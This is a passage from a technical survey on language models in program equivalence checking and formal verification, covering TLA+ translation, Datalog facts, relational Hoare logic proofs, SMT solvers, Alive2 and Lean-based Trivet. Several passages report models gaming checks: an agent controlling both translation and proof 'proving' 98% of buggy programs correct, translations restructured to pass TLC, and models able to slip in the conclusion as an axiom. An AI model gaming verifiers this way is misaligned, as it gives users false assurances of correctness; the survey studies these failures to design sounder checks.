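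The best model, DeepSeek-V3, produced a description that passed TLC on 51.75% of first attempts, and at least one of three attempts passed for 66.25% of programs. Both figures include corrections the model made after seeing TLC's error messages. With two worked examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-V2.5's pass rate rose from 12.75% to 44.33%.

A translation can pass TLC without being faithful, because the language model can restructure the program to make it pass. Chen and colleagues therefore measured faithfulness by comparing each generated description's states with those of a hand-corrected reference. On average, DeepSeek-V3's descriptions contained 49.55% of the reference states. When an ordinary program first converted the Python code into a form closer to TLA+, the overlap rose to 68.54%, but the share of programs with at least one passing attempt fell from 66.25% to 56%.

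Some errors came from differences between the languages, such as TLA+ numbering list elements from 1 instead of 0. Others were omissions. In one case, the model left out a call to `.lower()`, which converts text to lower case. The tests exposed this because TLC can run the description on specific inputs. A list of `flow` and `controldep` facts cannot be run this way, so no test would fail if the formalizer dropped `.lower()` from both programs.

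All eight models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, used current frontier models and found that a translation can still be badly wrong, even when the verifier is sound. The test set contained 103 correct Python programs and 103 buggy ones, each with a property that it should satisfy. In one baseline, an agent translated the program and proved the property with the verifier's help, with no separation between the two tasks. It "proved" the property for 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones.

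Because the verifier checks proofs soundly, any proof that a buggy program is correct must be about a different program, a different property or different running conditions. Lahiri's own method works in stages, hiding the goal from the model during translation and preventing the model from changing the translation during the proof search. This version gave a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs and was right 92% of the time. Most of the remaining errors came from wrong assumptions about which inputs the program should accept.

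These experiments concern properties of single programs, but the risk applies to equivalence too. The formalizer that Sistla and colleagues use receives both programs at once. Its instructions describe them as "very similar except for minor and local modifications" and ask it to explain whether they are equivalent. Given that prompt, a model could easily copy its facts about the first program to the second and miss a small edit. Using a separate call for each program would prevent this copying. Separate calls would probably also produce more cases where a fact is recorded for one program but omitted for the other. This would cause more false rejections, which are usually better than false acceptances.

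### Taking facts from a compiler or an analysis tool

Compilers and tools such as CodeQL and Joern derive facts from code by fixed procedures. Given the same code and settings, they produce the same facts, and they don't skip a line because it looks unimportant. The checker's designers can allow for a procedure's known limitations, for example by having the checker return "inconclusive" whenever the code uses a feature that the tool doesn't handle, but a model's omissions are much harder to anticipate.

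Tools still make mistakes, particularly with languages that leave decisions until the program runs. Consider two lines of Python:

```
handler = getattr(obj, name)
handler()
```

When a program looks up a function by a name stored in a variable, the code alone may not show which function it calls. A tool can list every function that might match, which leads to false rejections, or it can leave the call out. If a deterministic tool leaves the call out of both programs, a rewrite that changes the variable's value may look equivalent to the original and be falsely accepted, just as it might if a language model had missed the call.

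Liu and colleagues consider their model's 93.22% accuracy comparable to that of static analysis tools, which an earlier study measured at between 77.4% and 99.2%. The comparison is loose, because Liu and colleagues counted functions whose dependencies were all correct after filtering, and the earlier study may have counted something else. The earlier results do show that facts extracted by a tool can be wrong. The missing call to `prepareRow` is an example from Java, where types are fixed in advance, which should make the analysis easier.

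The other, practical difficulty is that a compiler can't supply facts about a fragment that doesn't compile. Some tools don't need the code to compile. Joern, for example, can build its graph from a Java source tree. But a tool that works without a project's libraries has to make assumptions about what the missing functions do.

Analysing a whole repository also takes time. Liu and colleagues report that building a dependency graph for more than 100,000 lines of code can take hours, and the graph needs updating when the code changes. For one function in their study, a competing system that builds the full graph with analysis tools took 261.61 seconds to do so. Such delays may be acceptable for an overnight check, but not for one that runs after every edit.

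### Letting the model fill in part of the analysis

A mixed design uses an analysis tool for the facts and a model for the parts that need interpretation. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, tested how much of the work to give the model, using 20 questions about two Java projects, such as how user input reaches a database call. The model had to get each answer from Joern's graph of the project in one of three ways: writing a query in Joern's own language, filling in a form that fixed code turned into a query, or calling a series of analysis tools and summarising the results.

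| Model | Writes the query | Fills in a form | Calls tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | 55.0% | no usable result |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |

The percentages show how often the result matched the result of a hand-written query. The form worked best for every model, although the small models often failed to fill it in correctly. The models are old and there were only 20 tasks, each repeated three times, so the ranking of the three designs is more informative than the exact percentages.

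When the models wrote queries directly, at least 98% of the attempts ran without an error, but fewer than half returned the right result. In the database example, for instance, the model has to work out that the relevant Java function is called `execute`. If it enters a different name, Joern may correctly return no matching flow. In an equivalence check, that fact would then be missing, and Datalog would treat the flow as absent. A cautious design would return "inconclusive" when a query names a function that doesn't occur in the code.

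*LLM-Integrated Declarative Program Analysis* (Baradaran, Nazari and Raghothaman, 2026) gives the model an even smaller role. Its system, SemQL, extends CodeQL with yes-or-no questions that a model answers. For example, a Java convention requires constant names to be in capitals, with underscores between words. CodeQL can list the fields marked as final, but it can't detect that `MAXSIZE` is two words, so SemQL has the model check each name.

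SemQL applies the ordinary CodeQL conditions first and sends the model only the cases that remain undecided. For example, if final and non-final fields follow different naming rules, asking the model to check every field against both rules would take twice as many calls as necessary. This order also limits the errors the model can make, because it can misjudge a field but can't invent or omit one. The model's answers form a finite list that a person can inspect.

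One SemQL query is close to what an equivalence checker needs. It asks the model whether an expression inside an assertion has side effects. The model flags `list.remove(null)` from the text alone, since removing something from a list changes it. The query imitates the judgement of a programmer reading the code, and Baradaran and colleagues point out that it is not meant as a sound analysis. A function with a harmless name can still change the program's state.

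The same division of work would suit the Datalog check. An analysis tool could supply the definitions, flows and control dependencies for both programs, and the model could suggest which variables correspond. If the rules require each watched variable to match the one the caller reads in its place, a wrong suggestion can cause only a false rejection.

The side effects of library functions whose source is missing are harder to determine. If the checker relies on the model's judgement that a function changes nothing, that judgement becomes part of the trusted base. The safe default is to assume that an unknown function may change anything it can reach, though the checker will then reject some true claims of equivalence.

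## Equivalence proofs written by models and checked step by step

In the Datalog method, a false fact can pass unnoticed because the rules don't take the code as input. Wang and colleagues avoid this by having the model write a proof in relational Hoare logic. Each step includes the two pieces of code it is about, and the final step must be about the two original programs. The model chooses how to divide the programs and what to prove about each part, and the proof is then checked against fixed rules.

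The idea that whatever transforms a program should also supply the proof is older than language models. *Credible Compilation* (Rinard, 1999) proposed a compiler that generates the proof itself, whereas translation validation uses a separate analyzer. *Simple Relational Correctness Proofs for Static Analyses and Program Transformations* (Benton, 2004) used relational Hoare logic to justify compiler optimisations, such as moving a calculation out of a loop when its result never changes. Compiler designers can work out the reasoning for each optimisation in advance because the set is known, but a language model may restructure a program in any way, so it has to find the proof as well.

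### Relational judgments

A relational judgment has this form:

```
C ~ D : Φ ⇒ Φ′
```

C and D are pieces of code. The precondition Φ relates their starting states, and the postcondition Φ′ relates their final states. A valid judgment here also requires that C and D either both terminate or both run forever. For whole programs, Φ is equality of inputs and Φ′ is equality of outputs, but at intermediate points the model can use whatever relations suit the code.

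Both programs may use the same variable names, so x⟨1⟩ stands for x in the first program and x⟨2⟩ for x in the second. The earlier example with `x := x + 1` and `y := y + 2` then becomes

```
x := x + 1  ~  y := y + 2  :  y⟨2⟩ = 2x⟨1⟩  ⇒  y⟨2⟩ = 2x⟨1⟩
```

As before, the assignment rule reduces this to arithmetic by substituting the assigned expressions into the postcondition. If the second program added 3 instead of 2, the precondition would have to imply y⟨2⟩ + 3 = 2(x⟨1⟩ + 1). The values x = 0 and y = 0 satisfy the precondition but give 3 = 2, so the checker would reject the step.

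### What has to hold at the loop head

Loops are harder because a proof can't deal with every pass separately. The basic rule for a pair of loops needs an invariant, here a relation between the two programs' states that holds whenever both are about to test whether to continue. The invariant must hold at the first test and guarantee that both tests have the same result, and one pass through both loop bodies must preserve it. The loops therefore either stop after the same number of passes or both run forever.

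Wang and colleagues use two versions of a Mandelbrot loop to show how prose arguments can go wrong at this point. The calculation starts at the point (0, 0) and repeatedly replaces (x, y) with (x² − y² + cx, 2xy + cy). It counts the steps until x² + y² exceeds 4, when the point has "escaped", or until the count reaches a limit n. This simplified pair has the same difficulty:

```
Original:
    x = 0; y = 0; k = 0; status = RUNNING
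    while status == RUNNING:
        (x, y) = (x*x - y*y + cx, 2*x*y + cy)
        k = k + 1
        if x*x + y*y > 4:
            status = ESCAPED; x = 0; y = 0
        else if k == n:
            status = LIMIT
    return k

Rewrite:
    x = 0; y = 0; k = 0
    while k < n and x*x + y*y <= 4:
        (x, y) = (x*x - y*y + cx, 2*x*y + cy)
        k = k + 1
    return k
```

The two programs are equivalent whenever n is at least 1, but one plausible argument for this relies on a false relation. The argument is that both loops perform the same calculation, so x, y and k are always equal and the loops stop together. When cx = 1, cy = 0 and n = 10, x goes from 0 to 1, 2 and then 5, where the point escapes. The original resets its coordinates before it returns to the loop head, so it arrives there with (0, 0), while the rewrite arrives with (5, 0).

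Another argument leaves out the coordinates and claims only that k is equal in both programs and that both stop when the point escapes or k reaches n. This is true, but equal values of k don't guarantee that the tests agree. That relation alone would allow the original to have the status ESCAPED while the rewrite is still at (0, 0) and about to continue. The proof has to connect the status in the original to the coordinates in the rewrite.

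An invariant with three cases does this. In every case k is equal in both programs, and one of the following also holds:

| Case | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Still running | Status is RUNNING | Same x and y as the original, x² + y² ≤ 4 and k < n |
| Escaped | Status is ESCAPED | x² + y² > 4 |
| Limit reached | Status is LIMIT | k = n |

Both programs start in the first case, since n is at least 1. Both loop tests are true in the first case and false in the other two, so only the first case leads to another pass. In that pass, both programs compute the same new point. If that point has escaped, they are in the second case. If it has not, they are in the third case when k has reached n and back in the first case otherwise. When the loops end, k has the same value in both programs, so they return the same result. Each of these steps is simple enough for a solver to check.

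Two equivalent loops can take different numbers of passes. Naumann compares a loop that computes a factorial with a version that does useful work only on every second pass. The simplest proof matches two passes of the slower loop with one pass of the faster one, and he describes a rule that lets either loop advance alone. The rules that Wang and colleagues give the models can unroll a loop and remove a loop that never runs, but they don't include Naumann's rule. A model given such a pair may be unable to prove the loops equivalent.

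### Joining the pieces

The sequential composition rule splits each program into two consecutive parts and proves one judgment about the first parts and another about the second parts:

```
C1 ~ D1 : Φ1 ⇒ Φ1′          C2 ~ D2 : Φ2 ⇒ Φ2′
Φ implies Φ1       Φ1′ implies Φ2       Φ2′ implies Φ′
──────────────────────────────────────────────────────
C1; C2  ~  D1; D2  :  Φ ⇒ Φ′
```

The middle implication connects the two judgments by requiring that what the first parts establish implies what the second parts assume. The proof can fail at this step even if both judgments are valid.

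Conjunctive composition proves several properties of the same two programs separately and then combines them. Wang and colleagues extend the earlier example to show why this is useful:

```
C:  x := x + 1;  z := 2 * x;  w := z + 1
D:  y := y + 2;  w := y + 1;  z := y
```

The goal is to show that if y⟨2⟩ = 2x⟨1⟩ at the start, both programs end with the same values of z and w. For example, if x is 3 and y is 6, both programs finish with z = 8 and w = 9. This is difficult to show because C computes z before w, and D computes them in the opposite order.

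To prove that C and D agree on z, the model can split C after its second assignment and D after its first. At that point, z⟨1⟩ = 2x⟨1⟩ and y⟨2⟩ = 2x⟨1⟩. The proof for the remaining code needs only z⟨1⟩ = y⟨2⟩, which follows from these two equations. To prove that they agree on w, the model can split C after its first assignment and D after its second. No single split works for both variables, but conjunctive composition allows a different one for each.

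### Assumptions and soundness

A model can leave a judgment unproved by marking it as an assumption. The proof lists every assumption it still depends on, and the model can remove one by proving it later. Only judgments about code can be assumptions. The checker must always confirm the implications that connect them.

Wang and colleagues prove that a completed proof establishes its final judgment under these conditions:

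- The language is deterministic, and in a sequence of two commands the second starts from the state in which the first ends.
- The rules for individual commands are sound for that language.
- The tool that checks implications never accepts a false one.
- Every remaining assumption is true.

In the implementation, cvc5, an SMT solver, checks the implications and the remaining assumptions. A proof is accepted if its steps follow the rules, cvc5 validates those implications and assumptions, and the final judgment matches the task. An accepted proof can therefore contain very little reasoning by the model. The model could even assume that the whole programs are equivalent and leave cvc5 to prove it. The prompt tells models not to use assumptions as a shortcut when they could derive the claim, but the acceptance test doesn't enforce this.

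### Two unfamiliar languages

The experiment used two small programming languages, so that models could rely less on patterns learned from common ones. Both have integer variables, assignments, conditionals and loops. ProcLang-Obs replaces the usual operator symbols with unfamiliar ones, such as □ for addition and △ for multiplication. ProcLang-Alt uses the same symbols as ProcLang-Obs, but its conditionals run the second branch when the test is true, and its loops continue while the test is false.

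Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the program templates and proposed rewrites that changed the control flow. For about two thirds of the pairs, a separate program inserted one or two calculations, written directly in one member of the pair and in a more roundabout way in the other. Wang and colleagues kept a pair only if cvc5 validated that the two programs were equivalent. This produced 100 pairs in ProcLang-Obs, which they translated into ProcLang-Alt. Each pair contains 25 to 86 statements in total, with a median of 42.

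Five models received three tasks for each pair: run both programs on a given input, decide in ordinary prose whether the programs were equivalent, and write a formal proof of equivalence. The proof prompt included the 36 rules for individual commands and the four composition rules. It also included the claim to prove, so the model didn't have to decide first whether the claim was true.

The table combines both languages, giving 200 tasks per model:

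| Model | Correct verdict in prose | First proof accepted | Proof accepted with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100% | 94% | over 97% |
| Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 79.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% | about 50% |
| All models | 90.6% | 56.4% | 79.7% |

(The last figure for Qwen follows from the overall total and the results of the other four models.)

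Qwen would rank second if models were scored only on their verdicts, as in the benchmarks described earlier, but it produced the fewest accepted first proofs. It computed both outputs correctly for more than 90% of the pairs in each language, so an inability to follow the programs on a single input doesn't explain this result. Across all models, 377 tasks had a correct verdict but a first proof that was not accepted. On another 35 tasks, a model wrongly called the programs different in prose but produced an accepted proof when told to prove them equivalent.

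Reversing the tests in ProcLang-Alt reduced correct verdicts from 96.2% to 85%, and Luna's from 91% to 66%. The share of first proofs accepted fell only from 58% to 54.8%. This may be because the proof prompt supplies rules adapted to the reversed tests, which a model can apply as written, whereas a model working in prose has to keep track of the fact that "true" means "stop".

### Where the proofs fail

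A proof can be rejected even if its reasoning is sound. The checker could not read 170 of the 436 first proofs that were rejected. The models had to write each proof in JSON, a structured text format, and copy an earlier conclusion exactly whenever they used it. The table shows how many of each model's 200 first responses had each kind of problem, and one response can have several.

| Problem | Sol | Opus | GLM | Luna | Qwen |
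|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed response | 1 | 58 | 51 | 44 | 76 |
| Wrongly applied rule | 6 | 2 | 11 | 77 | 25 |
| False assumption | 2 | 7 | 32 | 31 | 16 |
| False connecting implication | 3 | 5 | 3 | 29 | 3 |
| Step relies on a conclusion not in the proof | 1 | 23 | 2 | 57 | 4 |
| Proves something other than the goal | 0 | 5 | 10 | 21 | 10 |

Opus's errors were mostly in formatting and in citing its own earlier steps. It rarely misapplied a rule or made a false assumption, so its 54.5% is weak evidence of how well it understood the programs. Luna made far more errors in the structure of the argument, and GLM's most common substantive error was making a false assumption.

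A review that checks each claim separately would miss false connecting implications. cvc5 validated every assumed claim in 542 first responses, but 32 of these still contained a false connecting implication. Luna wrote 23 of the 32. In 19 of those, it joined two consecutive parts of the programs even though the first did not establish what the second required.

Opus made an error of this kind with a variable called `step`. Its invariant established only that `step` was equal in both programs, positive and not 1, but the next part of the proof needed `step` to be 2. The solver found that 3 also satisfies the invariant, so the implication fails. Even if `step` can never be 3 when the programs run, the proof can't use that fact unless the invariant rules out 3.

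One of GLM's false assumptions came from a similar omission. One loop body sets `weight` to `counter * factor` and the other sets it to `counter * 2`. These agree if `factor` is 2, but GLM left that condition out of its invariant. If both bodies start with `counter = -3` and `factor = -1`, the first sets `weight` to 3 and the second sets it to −6. GLM's claim about the loop bodies is therefore false, even though the two programs are equivalent. Across all models, cvc5 refuted 11.8% of the assumed claims about loops and 5.3% of the other assumed claims.

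### What feedback repaired

With feedback, the model first gets a few chances to correct a malformed response. The system then prompts it to prove its own assumptions, and any assumptions in those smaller proofs, up to three levels deep. Next, the checker lists the remaining problems and the model edits its proof, for at most two rounds. If cvc5 refutes a claim, the feedback includes which condition failed but not the counterexample.

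Proofs were easiest to repair when the first problem was a rejected step, with 125 of 159 such tasks ending in an accepted proof. The figure was 126 of 170 for unreadable responses, 35 of 61 for failed solver checks, and 17 of 46 for proofs of the wrong goal.

These repairs add up to 303 tasks, but the number of accepted proofs rose by only 233, from 564 to 797. About 70 tasks whose first proof was accepted must therefore have ended without an accepted proof. The likely cause is the stage in which models try to prove their assumptions. The system inserts the smaller proofs before checking them, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge can introduce errors. Keeping the first proof as a fallback would have left 867 tasks with an accepted proof.

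It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the feedback itself. A model could write up to three full proofs for each task, and the reported result is the best of them. Wang and colleagues didn't test three independent attempts without feedback. Opus's rise from 54.5% to 97.5% is probably too large for chance alone, and most of its first failures were of a kind that an error message makes easy to fix. A comparison with independent attempts would be useful for the smaller improvements.

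### How much of the proof the model derives

Wang and colleagues measure derivational coverage by counting how many statements in the two programs are covered by the remaining assumptions. If assumptions cover 20% of the statements, the model has derived the behaviour of the other 80% with the rules.

On the 146 tasks where both Sol and Luna produced accepted proofs with feedback, assumptions covered 6.61% of the statements in Sol's proofs and 76.62% in Luna's. Of these proofs, 93 of Sol's and two of Luna's contained no assumptions.

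In one of these tasks, the two programs contain the same conditional with its test negated and its branches swapped:

```
Program 1:  if aux == 0: do nothing           else: cursor = cursor + 1
Program 2:  if not (aux == 0): cursor = cursor + 1    else: do nothing
```

Sol applied a rule to show that the original and swapped conditionals do the same thing, and handled a second swapped conditional the same way. Luna assumed that the entire loop bodies preserved the relation it needed, and cvc5 confirmed that they did. Both proofs are correct, but only Sol's shows why the swap doesn't change what the program does.

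The difference was even larger without feedback. Assumptions covered 16.3% of the statements in Sol's accepted first proofs and 29.9% in Opus's, but about 94% in Luna's and Qwen's. In 38 of Luna's 81 accepted proofs and 50 of Qwen's 80, the model derived nothing about any statement. Sol used the loop rule, which requires an invariant, in 77.1% of its accepted proofs. Luna and Qwen used it in about 17% of theirs and left every loop to the solver in the rest.

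Feedback changed GLM's proofs the most, reducing the share covered by assumptions from 77.4% to 23.2%. In one case, GLM had assumed a claim that covered 26 statements. When asked to prove it, GLM wrote a 29-step proof that left eight statements under assumptions. Luna and Qwen still left about three quarters of their accepted proofs to the solver after feedback.

A model's acceptance rate can be higher on pairs meant to be harder, even though the model derives less. Luna's first proofs were accepted for 28.6% of the pairs with no inserted calculations and 50% of the pairs with two. But Luna had derived nothing in 20 of the 29 accepted proofs for pairs with two insertions. If such proofs don't count as accepted, its rate falls from 27.1% for pairs without insertions to 15.5% for pairs with two. Sol also derived less on the pairs with two. It left no assumptions in 60 of its 68 accepted proofs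 for pairs without insertions, but in only 16 of 53 for pairs with two.

A developer who only needs to know whether a rewrite is safe may not care whether the model or the solver did the proof, as long as the solver is right. Coverage matters more if the developer wants an explanation, or if the programs are too complicated for the solver to check all at once.

### Models as judges of their own claims

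A cheaper design would let the model check its own proof. To test this, Wang and colleagues extracted the assumptions and connecting implications from each model's proofs. They gave these claims back to the same model one at a time, along with the rules of the language, and asked whether each was true. The models' answers agreed with cvc5's in 98.82% of cases, with rates from 96.21% for Qwen to 99.98% for Sol.

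Most of the claims were true, however, so a model could score well by approving nearly everything. It matters more that the models accepted 27 of the 411 claims that cvc5 refuted, or 6.6%. Errors also accumulate over a proof, as they do when a model extracts facts. If errors are independent, a judge that is right about 98.82% of claims will judge a 20-claim proof without a mistake about 79% of the time. Mathematical proofs in ordinary language seem to be no easier to judge. In *LeanPRM* (2026), four commercial models labelled every step correctly in 71.7% to 80.3% of proofs.

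Sol's near-perfect agreement suggests that the strongest models may soon make few such mistakes on programs this small. But the solver is already available and takes little compute to run on a single claim, so there is little reason to replace it with the model here.

### What an accepted proof guarantees

The soundness theorem assumes that cvc5 never validates a false claim about the language, whose integers have no size limit. In practice, cvc5 first checks each claim with 16-bit numbers and unrolls loops between 10 and 80 times. If that check is inconclusive, cvc5 repeats it with inputs between −7 and 7. Wang and colleagues later reran the checks that were still inconclusive, first with unlimited integers and then with progressively wider input ranges.

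The refutations are reliable because the system confirms every counterexample by running both programs with unlimited integers. The validations are less reliable. For example, x ≤ 32,767 is true of every signed 16-bit number but not of every integer, and a difference between two loops that first appears on pass 81 could go undetected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the solver's results apply to unlimited integers only if the arithmetic carries over and the unrolling covers all the relevant passes.

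A proof that uses the loop rule avoids the second problem. The model supplies an invariant and derives one pass through the loop bodies, and the argument then covers any number of passes. cvc5 only has to check implications that contain no loops. When the model assumes the whole loop, the result depends on unrolling. Sol's proofs therefore tend to give a stronger guarantee than Luna's, although the study counts both as accepted.

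The solver checks can also miss differences in termination, because a check fails only if both programs terminate with results that violate the postcondition. An assumption that pairs an endless loop with a loop that stops could therefore pass. This probably had little effect on the experiment, because the prompt for generating programs asked for loops with an obvious limit, but it would matter for ordinary code.

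The study doesn't measure how often the method catches a false claim of equivalence, because all 100 pairs in each language are equivalent. A program that always answered "equivalent" would score 100% on the verdict task. The 411 refuted claims show that the solver catches false statements inside a proof, and the theorem gives good reason to expect that most false claims about whole programs would fail too. The most informative test would use pairs of programs that behave differently only outside the solver's limits, for example after the 80th pass of a loop.

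Because the experiment kept only pairs that cvc5 could validate, the solver had already established the equivalence of every pair, within its limits, without help from a model. The results show that models can write such proofs, but not yet that their proofs settle cases the solver can't settle alone.

### Beyond small languages

The two ProcLang languages lack the functions, arrays, memory and external input that real programs have. Cryptography provides better evidence that models can write relational proofs about complicated programs. A security proof often shows that an attacker can hardly distinguish between two programs that make random choices. *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) describes a probabilistic version of relational Hoare logic for such proofs, and notes that some of the original rules are unsound when programs can behave randomly.

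*ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai et al., 2026) presents a system of language-model agents that write proofs for EasyCrypt, a proof assistant that supports this kind of reasoning. A cryptographer supplies the description of the scheme and the main theorem. One agent divides the theorem into smaller statements, and others try to prove them, with EasyCrypt checking every step. If an attempt fails, the first agent can divide the theorem differently. The system took two hours to complete a proof for MEE-CBC, an encryption scheme whose original proof took experts several person-weeks. It took about five hours for ChaCha20-Poly1305, a widely used encryption standard whose original proof took an estimated few person-months.

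Ma and colleagues found that strong models working without this system often failed on proofs of this size. One common mistake was to replace a function call with the function's code too early. EasyCrypt accepts the step, and it looks like progress, but the model can no longer use an equivalence already proved about that function. It has to prove the same thing again from the code or give up. This problem couldn't arise with the pairs in the ProcLang experiment, because the languages have no functions.

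The way a system presents the proof task can also make a large difference. *Scratchy* (Ren, Li and Zhang, 2026) gave four models ten EasyCrypt tasks, some of which required relational invariants. With the best text-only prompt, 11 of 40 proofs passed EasyCrypt's check. When the prompt included a diagram showing which facts and rules each part of the proof depended on, 25 passed. With a generic diagram or one whose connections were shuffled, at most 20 passed, so part of the benefit may come from having any picture at all. With only ten tasks, the difference between 20 and 25 could easily be chance.

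## Solvers and proof assistants that decide the claim from the code

Several systems published in 2026 divide the work much as the ProcLang experiment did, but for languages in practical use: x86-64 machine code, LLVM's intermediate language, C and SQL. A model proposes a rewrite, part of a proof or a description of a function, and a tool with its own formal definition of the language decides whether the claim holds. The tool works from the code and takes no facts from the model, so a bad proposal can leave a true claim unproved but can't make the tool accept a false one. The tool could still accept a false claim if it or its definition of the language contains a mistake.

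### Asking a solver for a difference

A tool can compare two pieces of code that have no jumps or loops by running both symbolically, using variables for the unknown inputs and deriving a formula for each output. For example, if the registers RAX and RBX hold x and y, the instruction `ADD RAX, RBX` leaves x + y in RAX, wrapping around at 2⁶⁴. An SMT solver then searches for an input on which the outputs differ. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such input exists, and the two pieces of code give the same outputs from every starting state the formulas cover.

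Ueyama and Shinagawa (2026), in *sail-x86*, give an example from the video program FFmpeg. One of its routines multiplies two 8-bit numbers, a and b, divides the product by 255 and rounds down. A language model proposed a shorter calculation:

```
x = a * b

Original:  (x + 1 + ((x + 1) >> 8)) >> 8
Rewrite:   ((x + 128) * 257) >> 16
```

Here `>> 8` drops the last eight binary digits, which divides by 256 and rounds down, and `>> 16` does the same with 65,536. The solver has to find 8-bit values of a and b that give different results. One such pair is a = 128 and b = 1, which makes x 128. The original computes 129 >> 8, which is 0. The rewrite computes 256 × 257 = 65,792, which is just over 65,536, so it returns 1. The rewrite is a common way to divide by 255, but it rounds to the nearest whole number instead of rounding down.

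Tests that set either input to 0 or 255 would miss this, because x is then a multiple of 255, no rounding takes place and the two versions agree. Replacing 128 with 1 in the rewrite makes it round down for every possible x, and the same query then has no solution. A developer could try all 65,536 combinations of inputs this small, but the solver's answer is much more useful for two 64-bit inputs, which have 2¹²⁸ combinations.

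### Shorter machine code for seven programs

Ueyama and Shinagawa wrote a formal definition of x86-64, the instruction set of most desktop and server processors, and used it to check rewrites of hand-written assembly. The code came from seven widely used programs, including FFmpeg, OpenSSL and the Linux kernel. They extracted blocks of 4 to 60 instructions with no jumps, and asked GPT-6 Astra to shorten each of the 5,446 blocks that their tool could analyse. A rewrite had to leave the same values in every register and flag that later code might read, and store the same data in memory. The model proposed a shorter version of 789 blocks:

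| Result | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 714 |
| Refuted with a counterexample | 41 |
| Unresolved within the time limits | 29 |
| Did not assemble | 5 |

Together, the proved rewrites cut their blocks from 12,186 instructions to 10,750. The experiment did not measure speed. In a similar experiment, a model shortened a routine in libjpeg-turbo from 27 instructions to 13. The routine computes (3s + l + 1)/4, rounded down, for a sample s and its neighbour l. The original widens each number to make room for the multiplication. The rewrite averages s with l, rounding up, and then averages the result with s, rounding down. A reader would need some time to confirm that both versions always give the same result, but the solver confirmed this automatically.

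Of the 41 refuted proposals, 39 deleted an instruction that changes the stack pointer, which marks where a function's temporary data is. Nothing later in the block used the new value, so the model treated the instruction as unnecessary, but the code after the block depends on it. A developer who merged every proposal without checking would have introduced a fault in about one of every 19 rewrites.

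The solver had trouble with some kinds of arithmetic. In the separate experiment, it timed out on a rewrite from Linux's encryption code that multiplies polynomials with 128 binary coefficients, a task known to be very hard for such solvers. For blocks that use memory, the check sets index registers to fixed small values, so its proofs cover all the data that the block might read but not every address that it might use.

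Branches in the definition were another obstacle. Intel's manual uses "if" statements to describe many instructions, and symbolic execution has to follow both outcomes of each. An instruction that processes 16 numbers, with one "if" for each number, can produce 2¹⁶ paths. Ueyama and Shinagawa had a language model rewrite the definition to remove most of these branches, and used a solver to prove each rewrite equivalent to the code it replaced. This raised the share of blocks that the tool could execute within a minute from 76% to 92%.

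### Alive2 and its limits

Alive2 uses a solver in the same way for LLVM's intermediate language, which compilers for C, C++, Rust and other languages produce before they generate machine code. It checks refinement instead of equivalence. In *Alive2*, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran the tool on LLVM's own tests and reported 47 new bugs, of which developers had fixed 28 by publication. They designed it to avoid false alarms and accepted that it would miss some bugs.

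It checks loops only up to a bound, and it handles only one number width at a time. For example, x² and x⁴ are equal for all 2-bit numbers, because the arithmetic wraps around at 4. With 3-bit numbers, x = 2 gives 4 for x² but 0 for x⁴. A proof of equivalence at one width therefore doesn't establish equivalence at other widths.

The remaining limit is time, because the solver converts arithmetic into circuits of individual bits, and multiplication and division produce very large circuits. For unsigned integers, `(x / y) * y <= x` is true whenever y is not zero, and division by zero is undefined in LLVM, so a compiler may replace the expression with `true`. But Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, found that Alive2 could not verify the 32-bit version of this replacement in two hours.

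### Trivet: a proof outline with gaps for the model

Liao and colleagues built Trivet, which uses Lean to avoid these limits. Lean can state a theorem about every number width at once, and can use induction for loops. Writing Lean proofs normally takes a lot of expert work, so Trivet writes the routine parts itself and leaves the rest to a model:

1. An ordinary program reads the code before and after the optimisation and writes the theorem that the new version refines the old one.
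2. It finds every operation that could cause an error or an undefined result, and splits the proof into cases accordingly.
3. It completes the cases in which the old version has no defined result, because refinement then allows the new version more freedom.
4. For the remaining cases, it leaves gaps in the proof. The model must show that both versions return the same value and that the new one introduces no error.
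5. The model, GPT-5.5 working as an agent, fills the gaps. Lean's error messages guide its corrections.

Trivet accepts a proof only if Lean's core accepts it and it follows some further rules. The proof can't contain `sorry` or `admit`, which tell Lean to accept an unfinished step. It may use only Lean's standard axioms, since a model could otherwise add the conclusion as an axiom. It also can't change the theorem or the definitions of either program. Lahiri's experiment showed why this matters when an agent that controlled the translation as well as the proof "proved" nearly all the buggy programs correct.

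At the same time, Trivet uses another call to the model to look for a counterexample. The model supplies only a number width and input values. A fixed procedure then evaluates both versions at that width on those inputs and builds a Lean proof that refinement fails. Trivet reports whichever result Lean accepts first.

In one example with a loop, the compiler replaces repeated subtraction with a division:

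```
Old:  x = n / a;  q = 0
      while x >= b:
          x = x - b
          q = q + 1
      return q

New:  return n / (a * b)
```

The old code guarantees that `a * b` is not zero and doesn't overflow. The model has to supply the loop invariant q + ⌊x/b⌋ = ⌊n/(ab)⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, x starts at 33 and q at 0, so the sum is 0 + ⌊33/4⌋ = 8. Each pass subtracts 4 from x and adds 1 to q, which keeps the sum at 8. The loop stops when x is 1 and q is 8, which equals ⌊100/12⌋. The Lean proof covers any number of passes.

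Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 optimisations based on real LLVM cases, half of them valid:

| Optimisations | Trivet | Alive2 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, no loop, one width | 30 of 30 proved | 20 of 30 proved |
| Valid, no loop, any width | 30 of 30 proved | not supported |
| Invalid, no loop, one width | 30 of 30 refuted | 29 of 30 refuted |
| Invalid, no loop, any width | 30 of 30 refuted | not supported |
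| Valid, with a loop | 14 of 14 proved | not run |
| Invalid, with a loop | 13 of 14 refuted | not run |

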